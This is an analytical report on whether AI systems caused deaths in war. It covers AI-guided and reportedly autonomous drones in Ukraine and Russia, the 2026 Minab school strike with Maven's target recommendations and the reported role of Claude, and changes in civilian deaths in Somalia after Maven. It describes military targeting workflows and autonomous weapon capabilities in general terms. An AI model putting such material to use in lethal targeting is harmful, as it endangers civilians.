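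The comparison, and so the result of the but-for test, depends a great deal on the pilot. Ukrainian operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones typically succeed 10 to 15% of the time, but that highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50%. If guidance raised every pilot's success rate to 75% and never spoiled an attack that would have worked by hand, the share of guided hits that would have happened without it would be the pilot's old success rate divided by the new one.

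| Pilot | Success by hand | Success with guidance | Hits that would have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15% | 75% | 20% |
| Skilled, low end | 30% | 75% | 40% |
| Skilled, high end | 50% | 75% | 67% |

On these assumptions, a soldier killed in a guided attack would probably have survived without the software if the pilot was ordinary, but would probably have died anyway if the pilot was one of the best.

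Even the first result is uncertain, because a unit that misses can launch another drone. CSIS reports that guided attacks often need one or two drones per target, while unguided ones need eight or nine. If a unit has nine drones and is attacking soldiers who can't leave their trench, those soldiers will probably die with or without AI, and the software mainly saves drones. If the target is a truck that will be out of range in two minutes, the unit may not get a second attempt. A strict but-for count would require data on the pilot's skill, the number of drones available and what the target was doing, and nobody records all that for thousands of strikes a month.

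### Drones in service

In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about half of one percent of the nearly two million drones of all kinds it built that year. The share has almost certainly grown since, but the later figures are piecemeal and come largely from manufacturers. NORDA's chief executive told the technology site dev.ua that his company had scaled its modules to "tens of thousands of combat applications". NPR reported that dozens of Ukrainian units fly the Lupynis. The Bumblebee, a quadcopter with terminal guidance made by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's drone company, Swift Beat, has flown thousands of combat missions.

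Swift Beat also makes the Hornet, which has been attacking Russian supply lines far behind the front. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), a repost from France 24, gives its range as more than 100 km and its price as $6,000. Truck drivers that far back were once fairly safe from small drones. The case that AI made the difference is stronger for them than for soldiers in the trenches, whom pilots can reach with manually flown drones.

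Some of Ukraine's AI drones kill nobody directly because they attack other drones. The manufacturer SkyFall makes interceptors that chase Russia's Shahed drones, the flying bombs that hit Ukrainian cities. The interceptors made dozens of AI-assisted interceptions between November 2025 and June 2026, out of thousands in all, according to a New York Times article that The Lowdown Blog (2026) reposted. Interceptions like these probably save lives.

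Russia's most widespread example is the Molniya, which began as a volunteers' garage project. Every version now in mass production has basic terminal guidance. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 in September 2025, compared with about 400 Lancets, another attack drone. A Lancet costs around $50,000, while the first Molniyas cost about $300. An operator who flies Lancets said he could switch on an AI feature called "Ira" for the final approach. He can also leave it off, so a death from a Lancet strike doesn't by itself establish that AI steered the drone.

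Russia has also added AI to larger drones. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine has changed* (2026) says the first confirmed combat use of a Shahed with a camera and an AI module was on June 19, 2025. It adds that a newer model, the Geran-4, detects and strikes targets on its own.

### What Ukrainian developers leave to people

CSIS found in 2025 that decisions to attack remained "squarely in the human domain" on the Ukrainian side. Oleksandr Liannyi, a co-founder of the developer NORDA, said in early 2026 that the company still insists on human approval for strike decisions. The head of testing at The Fourth Law, another developer, told NPR that people select the targets. Ukraine's rules forbid fully autonomous targeting in the last stage of an attack, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026).

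The developers have technical reasons for caution as well as legal ones. Their software has difficulty tracking camouflaged or fast-moving targets, and both armies put out decoys such as inflatable tanks. Fog, snow, darkness and dense streets make recognition worse. CSIS also reports that AI can detect targets through camouflage that fools the human eye. These findings seem to conflict partly because both sides keep changing their camouflage. A model may do well against the netting in its training images but badly against newer netting, so engineers have to keep retraining it.

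A drone that mistakes a civilian for a soldier may kill them, which is a more serious error than missing a hidden tank and wasting the drone. Aleksandr Palamarchuk, a soldier in Ukraine's Azov Brigade, pointed out that the civilians at risk near the front are mostly Ukrainians, and said "You need to be 100 percent sure it's an enemy". His brigade is nevertheless experimenting with drones that take off, fly a mission and recognise targets by themselves. He thought Russia could go further with such drones sooner because it cared less about what it hit.

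Human approval could also remain but become more cursory. Liannyi described a system in which the drone finds a target and alerts the pilot, who looks at the picture and approves the attack. One pilot could then control many drones at once. The drone in this system is a target-recommendation system as well as a weapon, and the pilot's role begins to resemble that of the Israeli officers who spent about 20 seconds on each name.

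### Kills without a human choice

People have several times announced the first killing by a fully autonomous drone. The best-known early case comes from Libya, where the government in Tripoli drove back forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020. In March 2021, a panel of experts reported to the UN Security Council that remotely flown combat drones and autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish quadcopter, had hunted down Haftar's retreating convoys. The panel added that operators had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack without a data link, a capability it called "fire, forget and find". Many news outlets took this to mean that a drone had killed people autonomously.

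The panel did not state that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. The key sentence in its report groups several weapons, some of them remotely controlled, so it doesn't establish which weapon hit which vehicle. The panel also published no evidence that a Kargu-2 was searching for its own targets during an attack. The word "find" suggests that it could, but a drone can also fly without a link to its operator after the operator has locked it onto a truck. The chief executive of STM, the manufacturer, later said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. The report is reasonable evidence that a weapon with some autonomous functions was in use in Libya, but poor evidence that one killed anyone autonomously.

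New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* reported a more specific claim on June 10, 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the owner of a Ukrainian drone company, said that in a 2024 test, ten quadcopters were sent towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they found, and that they killed two Russian soldiers. After launch, the drones went into what he called "Terminator mode". AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that they had no video feed or connection to a pilot. His company has not repeated the test.

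If his account is right, this was a fully autonomous weapon. The main evidence is that account, which a drone maker gave two years after the event. Drones without a link couldn't have sent back pictures of what they hit, so someone must have learned of the two deaths in another way. Two months after he made the claim, Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated it as unconfirmed. The soldiers would also have been the kind of target the drones' operators intended, so some forecasting questions would not count their deaths.

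Mykhailo Fedorov has since confirmed that Ukraine has tried such weapons, though not that this test took place. Shortly after President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed him as defence minister, Fedorov said that Ukraine had carried out test strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea with a drone that chooses targets with no radio connection to a pilot. The drone was not in mass production, according to Kramer (2026), in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*. Fedorov did not mention deaths.

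The main Russian candidate is the V2U, a propeller-driven attack drone with a warhead of about three kilograms. A small Nvidia computer on board runs an image-recognition program. Ukrainian specialists who took apart drones from October and November 2025 found no modem or other means of communication, so nobody could have been flying them. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone and has kept using it despite civilian casualties.

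Bondar's most striking example is from May 2025, when seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a cluster of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. She takes this as a sign that the drones chose the target as a group. But V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 still had modems. The seven drones in May may have had them too, in which case an operator could have redirected them.

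The best-documented deaths occurred on July 6, 2026, in the southern Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. A small Russian drone flew towards a gas station, crashed into a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two other people. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reports that investigators examined the wreckage of this drone and others from attacks on the city. They found Nvidia modules and no antennas. One module was unencrypted, so they could see the terrain images the drone used to navigate and code listing the targets it had been trained to attack, such as propane tanks.

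That is much better evidence than anyone has for Libya or Bakhmut. It comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, and Ukraine is a party to the war, but New York Times reporters saw debris from two of the drones, and Nvidia confirmed what the module was. The evidence shows that Russian operators chose the gas station and left the software to choose an object there, most likely the propane tanks. The software failed to get the drone past a building on the way. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, described the weapon as "a preprogrammed tool" that had trained in virtual reality to follow certain objects.

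Whether to call this an autonomous weapon depends on how precisely a person must specify a target. If the target was the gas station, people selected it and the drone only worked out where to strike it. If the target was a tank, the software selected it. The but-for test is also inconclusive, because Russia could have sent a drone without AI to the station's coordinates, and nobody can tell whether that drone would have killed the same three people, more people, or none.

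Bondar told the newspaper that this would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. Earlier deaths may have gone undocumented because the explosions left no readable computer. In May 2025 the Ukrainian drone expert Serhii Beskrestnov said that Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 V2Us a day, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). If that rate lasted even a few months, Russia launched thousands of them, and it seems unlikely that none killed anyone until July 2026.

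Commentators have since used the word "autonomous" for weapons that leave much less to the software. *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (Gordon, 2026), a commentary published in The Intercept in August 2026, has an editor's introduction that describes a reported Ukrainian plan to close Moscow's airports by sending about 1,000 autonomous drones at them every night. Each drone would compare its camera's view with aerial maps, find the spot that looked like its target, and dive. Ukraine had not carried out the plan by then. According to the introduction, the plan could endanger passengers and airport staff. Because people would supply the picture of the target in advance, each drone would be closer to a guided missile than to the drones in Kokhanovskyy's account.

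### Drone casualties and the missing count

The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine found that short-range drones killed at least 395 civilians and injured 2,635 between February 2022 and April 2025, mostly in territory that Ukraine controls. In all of 2025, they killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288, up from 226 killed and 1,528 injured in 2024. These figures are minimums because the mission counts only cases it can verify.

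Most of these victims probably died because a person decided to attack. A pilot with a live camera can usually see that someone is a pedestrian, and the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, has concluded that Russia attacks clearly civilian targets to drive people out of areas near the front. Terminal guidance may have helped some of those pilots hit their targets, but the mission's figures don't show how many, because they sort deaths by type of weapon, not by how it was steered.

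Less is known about soldiers, although far more of them die. Fedorov, who championed drones as minister, says Ukrainian drones inflict about 95% of Russian casualties along the front. That figure includes the wounded and covers drones of every kind. Neither government publishes a breakdown of its dead by weapon, let alone by the software the weapon used.

Purchase records wouldn't fill the gap. If 0.5% of Ukraine's drones had AI guidance in 2024, and those drones succeeded five times as often as the rest, they would have accounted for about 2.5% of successful attacks. But this calculation wrongly assumes that every drone was an attack drone and that guided and unguided drones flew equally often. The guidance modules are also separate products that workshops can fit to many kinds of drone, so a drone that left the factory without AI may have it by the time it flies. Even when a drone has AI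 guidance, its pilot may never turn it on.

Examining a strike doesn't always show whether AI guided the weapon. After a Lancet hit a Ukrainian sea drone, the Lancet's maker suggested that AI had guided the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who studied the video thought the flight path looked more like a human pilot's, but even with good footage they could only give an opinion. Investigators usually have less evidence, because the explosion destroys the drone's computer. Ukrainian companies also encrypt their software to stop Russia copying it, which would hinder outside investigators too.

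A complete record of which drones steered themselves would still undercount AI-assisted deaths. The Ukrainian defence ministry's Avengers system identifies Russian equipment in live video and marks it on the maps drone pilots use. If a pilot flies a drone by hand into a truck that Avengers found and kills the driver, the death is AI-assisted even though the drone had no AI on board.

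## Minab, 2026: a school strike with more than a hundred dead

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Most AI-assisted deaths in Gaza and Ukraine came a few at a time, over thousands of strikes. The 2023 strike on the Hamas commander Ibrahim Biari did kill over 100 people, but AI only helped locate a man Israel already wanted to kill. At Minab, a target-recommendation system reportedly proposed the site itself, which was mistakenly chosen as a target. Of all known events, Minab is the closest to the disasters described in the 100-death forecasting questions.

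### The strike and its toll

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning, a Saturday and a school day. Teachers at the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab phoned parents and asked them to fetch their children, and at 10:15 state media announced that schools nationwide were closing. One father collected his 10-year-old son and heard the explosions ten minutes after leaving, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. The provincial governor said the strike happened at about 10:45. Another father, quoted in The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, said he reached the school at 11:20 and was waiting outside the front door when the first missile hit.

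The school shared a walled compound with a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. Its building had once belonged to the base, but Iran fenced it off between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images that The New York Times (2026) examined show three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. Just Security's legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails* describes three missiles hitting the school, the second of which struck a prayer room where the principal had gathered pupils after the first, but a UN fact-finding mission later counted two missiles.

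The missiles were Tomahawks, which neither Iran nor Israel has. ProPublica reported that the research group Bellingcat had authenticated a video of one landing next to the school. President Donald Trump first blamed Iran, then said four months later, "I don't think it was us". Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

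Iran shut down the internet that day and kept most foreign journalists out, so outsiders had to count the dead from a distance. The hospital and Airwars figures below come from the AP's reconstruction. Iranian officials gave their figures to the New York Times, and CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reported one version of the state-media toll. The UN mission's figures appear in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

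| Who counted | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors at the local hospital, by the end of the day | at least 108 | not given |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | at least 123 |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 |
| Iranian state media, according to Associated Press | 168 | not given |
| Iranian state media, according to CNN | at least 182 | at least 168 |
| Iranian officials | at least 175 | most |

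The Airwars count is the best supported, because the group spent months identifying victims by name. It found 123 children, all 13 or younger, and 34 adults, including 26 staff members and five parents. Human Rights Watch (2026) had earlier matched some of the names on Iranian lists with labels on body bags and caskets. One version of the state-media toll gives 168 as the total number of deaths, while the other gives it as the number of children killed. The Airwars list fits the first version better. Bloomberg investigated the strike in September and also put the number of children killed at 123 or more.

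All of these totals are over 100, and so are the counts of children alone. The victims died in one place on one morning, so a rule against adding up separate strikes would not exclude them.

### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have computers look through drone video that analysts had no time to watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir took over. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts that American forces used Maven's software in Syria in 2019. They also used it in Somalia. The Maven Smart System, the platform American forces used in Iran, grew out of that work.

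Maven mainly brings together data that used to be kept in separate systems. Drew Cukor, the project's first director, said that analysts once spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. By 2024, CENTCOM's version drew on 179 sources, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. The sources include satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, and the software shows them all on one map.

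For a moving target such as a truck, image-recognition models first search live video and put a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. The user selects a box. An algorithm then proposes aircraft or other weapons that could hit the target, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike from the same screen and watch the result. Tamara Rozouvan of the defence publication Janes, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports that the steps around the decision can be automated to the point where a person only has to approve the target.

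A naval base doesn't move, so it usually enters the system through a database of thousands of possible targets kept by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Each target has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its record up to date. Maven cross-references such records with other intelligence. Before the war, according to the Washington Post's sources, it suggested targets in Iran, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) adds that commanders can ask for a list of one type of target, such as radar stations or missile batteries. After a strike, the system can read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

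This makes a very fast campaign possible. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven matched the performance of the best targeting team of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. CSIS found that Maven helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what had been possible before. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a Foreign Policy In Focus commentary, reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

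The public figures on Maven's accuracy predate the war. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) presents these as overall figures. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes a narrower test in which Maven recognised a tank about 60% of the time in good weather and 30% in snow.

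On either reading, the figures measure how well software recognises an object in a picture. The building at Minab was easy to see, and the mistake was about who used it. The figures are therefore little help in explaining the strike on the school or estimating how many of the 13,000 targets were wrong. Even an error rate of 1% would have meant 130 wrongly chosen targets in 38 days.

### What Claude did

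Much of the early suspicion fell on Claude, a large language model, which is a program that learns from huge amounts of text and can answer questions in ordinary language. Its maker, Anthropic, agreed in November 2024 to let Palantir offer it on classified military networks. The military was still using Claude at the time of the strike, although the Pentagon was in a public dispute with Anthropic over the company's refusal to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

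According to CSIS, language models let Maven's users ask the system questions in plain English and can look for patterns in thousands of detections by image-recognition models. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Claude also scans and summarises documents. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which supplies satellite imagery, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition.

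Reporters disagree about whether Claude proposes targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) calls Claude an add-on, because the parts of Maven that combine data and assess damage are older than any language model. In that account, Claude helps the other parts work together and makes them simpler for the operator to use.

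The Decoder's figure matches the number of targets that all of Maven supported that day, so The Decoder probably credited one component with the whole system's output. The mistake is easy to make, because an officer who types a request and receives a ranked list has no particular reason to care which program ranked it. None of these accounts connects Claude with the record for the Minab school.

### Explanations from March to October

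On March 11 the New York Times reported that, according to a preliminary military inquiry, CENTCOM officers had created the strike's coordinates from outdated DIA data that still labelled the school building as a military target. Officers are supposed to check old data against newer NGA images, and investigators didn't yet know why nobody had done so. Investigators had also considered whether AI was to blame, but officials thought human error more likely.

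The Washington Post's sources, speaking the same day, were less sure what had happened. One said the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another knew of an arms depot in the same area that was on the target list, but couldn't say whether the school was hit by mistake or had been taken for the depot. The Post reported that Maven had identified the targets for the operation, but a former senior defence official warned against assuming it had found this one, because the US had planned for war with Iran for decades and the site was probably already on a list.

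A week later, Albergotti reported in the news outlet Semafor that his sources blamed the people who compile target lists and said AI would have been unlikely to make this error. An internet search could have revealed the school, and software that compares old and new satellite images could have picked out the new walls. Reviewers normally recheck each target 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can ask for such a comparison if something seems odd. Nobody could tell Albergotti whether reviewers had asked for one at Minab.

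This is good evidence about where the error began, but weaker about the rest. The sources were former officials and people who knew about parts of the campaign, and much of what they described was normal procedure. Albergotti worried that reviewers might not keep up with the number of targets AI can compile, but he treated this as a general danger rather than a possible cause of the strike.

The Los Angeles Times then reported, according to The Decoder's summary, that an analyst had noticed the school in 2019 and recorded the change to the site in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual data entry. Other staff reviewed the building several times without updating its record. A US official later gave the AP much the same account and said that the people who prepared targets did not know the building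 was a school.

In July, CNN's sources said that databases had flagged the intelligence on possible targets in Iran as badly out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets. The alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Two of the sources told CNN's Zachary Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that the decision to bypass the warnings contributed directly to the strike on the school.

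The warnings seem to have been about the age of the data, and nobody has reported one identifying the building as a school. But they change the account in the March reports. If CNN's sources are right, commanders received warnings from the military's own software that the records needed checking, and went ahead anyway.

In September, Bloomberg reported a larger role for AI, citing people involved in the unpublished Pentagon review. They said that military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven then recommended it as a target for the first day. According to EconoTimes' summary, they also said that some CENTCOM staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that work on proposed target lists had taken minutes rather than the hours it once took.

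*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter account of the same investigation, adds that some staff had reportedly expected Maven to flag out-of-date or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the Minab record. According to the newsletter, the Pentagon had also cut CENTCOM's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site.

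The newsletter's text does not fully support its headline. The reviewers listed overreliance on AI alongside old intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts, and overreliance is something people do. The Pentagon has not publicly blamed anyone or anything. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

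Bloomberg's account can be reconciled with CNN's, since a database can carry a general warning that many of its records are old while Maven fails to flag that one particular record conflicts with recent images. Bloomberg's account is harder to reconcile with the officials who said in March that new technology was an unlikely cause. But they were speaking less than two weeks after the strike, and they seem to have been considering machine error rather than people trusting a machine too much.

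In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that AI had helped with the targeting and that a human had made the final decision. This was his own assessment, not a finding. It is consistent with Cooper's statement during the war that humans always make the final decision on what to shoot. Bloomberg also did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack.

The Pentagon's findings could settle some of this. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that the officer leading the inquiry submitted them to CENTCOM in April, and that by July lawmakers were demanding their release. By then, CENTCOM had still not requested the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. An American official told CNN that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that review. On October 15, Bloomberg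 reported that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the November midterm elections. As of October 23, the Pentagon had not announced a release date.

### The chain of failures

Together, these reports describe a chain of failures. The evidence is stronger for some failures than for others, and only some involved AI.

1. **The old label stayed in the database.** The building really had belonged to the base, so the original label was correct. Nobody changed it when Iran turned the building into a school. People made this error, and AI had nothing to do with it.
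2. **The correction went to the wrong place.** The analyst's 2019 note sat in a tool that couldn't pass it to the target database. AI neither created this failure nor passed it on. A better connection between two computer systems would have been enough to prevent it.
3. **The no-strike list gave no protection.** The Pentagon keeps lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. A former official told the AP that staff knew the list was out of date, and that work on updating it stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office responsible. AI played no part here either.
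4. **Maven recommended the site.** According to Bloomberg's sources, the software took in the old label and proposed the compound for the first day. Here AI passed on an error that people had made. Just Security had suggested in the spring that Maven might have "laundered" the old classification, because a target that comes out of an advanced system looks as if somebody has checked it.
5. **Commanders bypassed the warnings.** Software flagged the age of the intelligence, and people chose to go on. AI did not create this error. The sources blamed the hurry to supply targets, which came from the commanders' own plans, although Maven was what made a list of that size practical.
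6. **Reviewers had less time.** Staff approved more than 1,000 targets for a single day, with minutes for work that used to take hours. This is where AI removed time in which someone might have noticed the school. Strictly speaking, it only made the saving possible. Commanders could have spent the hours they saved on checking, and used them to hit more targets instead.
7. **Some staff relied on Maven to find mistakes.** They expected the software to spot inconsistent intelligence, and it didn't. This looks like automation bias, with one difference from Gaza. The Israeli officers trusted a machine's judgement about people, while these officers seem to have trusted it to carry out a check that it may never have been designed to do. AI created no error here but gave people a reason not to look for one.
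8. **Nobody reviewed the risk to civilians.** The specialists who might have asked what was next to the base had mostly lost their jobs. Staff cuts explain this.
9. **A person approved the strike.** American procedure requires a legal review and a commander's approval. A lawyer who started from the DIA's label would have seen a naval building and no reason to object. Nothing published so far suggests that AI had a role in the approval itself, or that the missiles went astray.

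The first link has the best support, because satellite images confirm it and officials have never disputed it. Only the fourth, sixth and seventh links involve AI, and they depend on people who spoke anonymously to one news organisation and may have had reasons to spread the blame.

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was the war crime of "making a civilian object the object of an attack". Just Security had argued that such a charge was unlikely to succeed, because a mistake that began with an old database entry would fall well short of intent. But that was before CNN reported that commanders had bypassed warnings, and Just Security had also said that evidence of specific warnings would matter to the case against them.

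### Would the children have lived without Maven?

The but-for test gives no clear answer for Minab. The US could plausibly have made this mistake without Maven, because it has made similar ones before. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps and misidentified the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and the bombing killed three people. Crootof (2026), in Lawfare, compares Minab with two later American strikes in Afghanistan. One killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015, and the other killed ten civilians, seven of them children, in 2021. The Minab compound had probably been on a target list for years, and officers working from printouts would have had the same faulty record.

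But the test concerns the deaths, not the damage to the building, and the deaths depended on when the strike came. Iran closed its schools about half an hour before the governor's estimate of when the missiles struck, and parents were already collecting their children. If the strike had come that afternoon or the next day, it would probably have destroyed an almost empty school.

Maven may have affected that timing. If CSIS is right that the US could hit ten times as many targets on the first day as it could have before Maven, without Maven it would have struck about 100 places instead of 1,000. If the Minab compound was equally likely to fall anywhere on the list, its chance of being hit that day would have been one in ten. According to NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours*, Cooper said the campaign was twice the scale of the opening of the 2003 Iraq war, which the US fought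 without Maven. That smaller ratio would put the chance at about one in two.

Both estimates are probably too low, because commanders don't choose targets at random. Trump had made Iran's navy a top priority, and the base was close to the Strait of Hormuz. The missiles also arrived within the first hours of the war, which suggests that planners ranked the compound fairly high. Nobody has published its rank, but if it was among the hundred most important targets, they would probably have struck it that morning even without Maven. If it was number 900, a strike without Maven may well have come when the school was empty.

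Some experts think that more AI, such as an automatic check of each target against public maps, could have saved the children. Since the strike, CENTCOM, the Pentagon and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven so that it can re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Maven still can't correct the official database. These changes are evidence that better software might have caught the error, but they don't show that Maven caused the deaths, because the but-for test compares what happened with a war fought without Maven, not with one fought using a better version of it.

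The stricter meanings of "caused by AI" are easier to apply. AI was not the primary cause according to any published account, because people created the wrong record, ignored the warnings and approved the strike. Maven also did not act against human direction. It recommended a site that American records listed as a naval facility, during a campaign against Iran's navy. The case for blaming the software is weaker than in the hypothetical bakery case, where the software itself misidentified a civilian building as an arms depot, because at Minab the error was already in the records. This is true even though the death toll at Minab is above the minimum set in many forecasting questions.

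The Pentagon must already have the two facts that would do most to settle the but-for question. The first is whether the school's record was on the list before Maven began suggesting targets for this war. The second is how high planners would have ranked it if they could have struck only a few hundred sites on the first day.

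## Somalia: civilian deaths before and after Maven

The Pentagon rarely discloses which of its strikes used AI, so outsiders can seldom apply the but-for test to a particular strike. But they can compare the periods before and after the software was deployed in a war. Somalia suits this comparison because the Pentagon deployed Maven there very early, in December 2017.

By then the US had been carrying out covert raids and drone strikes in the country for more than a decade, mostly against the insurgent group al-Shabaab. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) takes the date from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which says the software went to Baledogle Airbase, where US special forces were stationed. This early version, which predated the Maven Smart System, only marked objects such as people and vehicles in drone video. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*,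 that the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there "wouldn't ruffle so many feathers".

### The count

Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007. In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published a comparison of civilian deaths before and after Maven. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports the figures below, except for deaths per strike, which are calculated from the first two rows.

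| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths rose by 54. Some of that increase goes with the larger number of strikes and some with the higher number of deaths per strike. If strikes had stayed as deadly as before, 153 of them would have killed about 60 civilians:

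153 × 0.39 ≈ 60

About 35 of the extra deaths (60 − 25) correspond to the increase in strikes, and about 19 (79 − 60) to more deaths per strike. The split depends on which change one applies first. If the original 64 strikes had been as deadly as the later ones, they would have killed about 33 people, so deadlier strikes would account for only eight extra deaths and more strikes for 46. Either way, most of the increase in deaths corresponds to the increase in strikes.

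Neither figure measures the effect of AI. The calculation splits the increase between how often the US struck and how many people the average strike killed, but it doesn't show why either rose.

The rise in deaths per strike is also less certain than the rise in strikes. About nine of the 64 strikes before Maven harmed civilians (one in seven), compared with about 31 of the 153 after (one in five). If the risk of harming civilians had not changed, a gap that large would still appear by chance roughly one time in four. Deaths per harmful strike hardly changed, going from about 2.8 (25 ÷ 9) to about 2.5 (79 ÷ 31), which suggests that harmful strikes became more common but not deadlier.

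The counts depend on which reports one accepts. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a range of 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, using only reports that Airwars rates as fair or that the US has confirmed. The two minimums in the comparison add up to 104, which is more than 91, so the comparison probably includes some weaker reports. Including every local allegation raises the range to 244 to 407. US forces have confirmed five deaths. Strikes are also hard to attribute because other countries bomb Somalia too. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that broad criteria for inclusion help to expose covert American strikes but can also lead researchers to blame the US for strikes by others.

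### The rules changed first

The most important alternative explanation for the rise is a directive that President Trump issued in March 2017, about nine months before Maven arrived. Under President Obama's rules, a strike in Somalia normally required near certainty that a lawful target was present and that no civilian would be killed or injured. Trump declared parts of the country an "area of active hostilities". According to Just Security's *Breaking the Silence on Civilian Casualties from U.S. Air Strikes in Somalia*, officials could then target anyone they were "reasonably certain" belonged to an armed group, however minor that person's role.

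Donald Bolduc, a retired general who commanded US special operations in Africa until June 2017, said that the military now judged people targetable by their age, sex, location and closeness to al-Shabaab. US Africa Command (AFRICOM) denied this. Airwars reported that AFRICOM's commander, General Thomas Waldhauser, had told journalists he would keep the near-certainty standard for civilians even though he no longer had to. If he did, the directive may have increased the number of strikes more than the danger each strike posed to civilians. But field research by Human Rights Watch (2017) had found that American forces did not always meet that standard even under Obama.

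The timing of the increase points to the directive, because on Amnesty International's figures strikes had already surged before Maven arrived. Space Daily's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate* gives Amnesty's count as 34 strikes between the declaration and the end of 2017, more than in the previous five years combined, and 47 in 2018. That is about 3.8 strikes a month before Maven arrived and 3.9 a month in the year after.

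Amnesty's 2018 strike rate doesn't account for the whole rise in the Airwars data, since two years at that rate would make 94 strikes, not 153. Airwars also counts strikes that the US has not acknowledged, and the pace may have risen again in 2019. Still, the "before" period includes about nine months under the looser rules, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either the directive or Maven.

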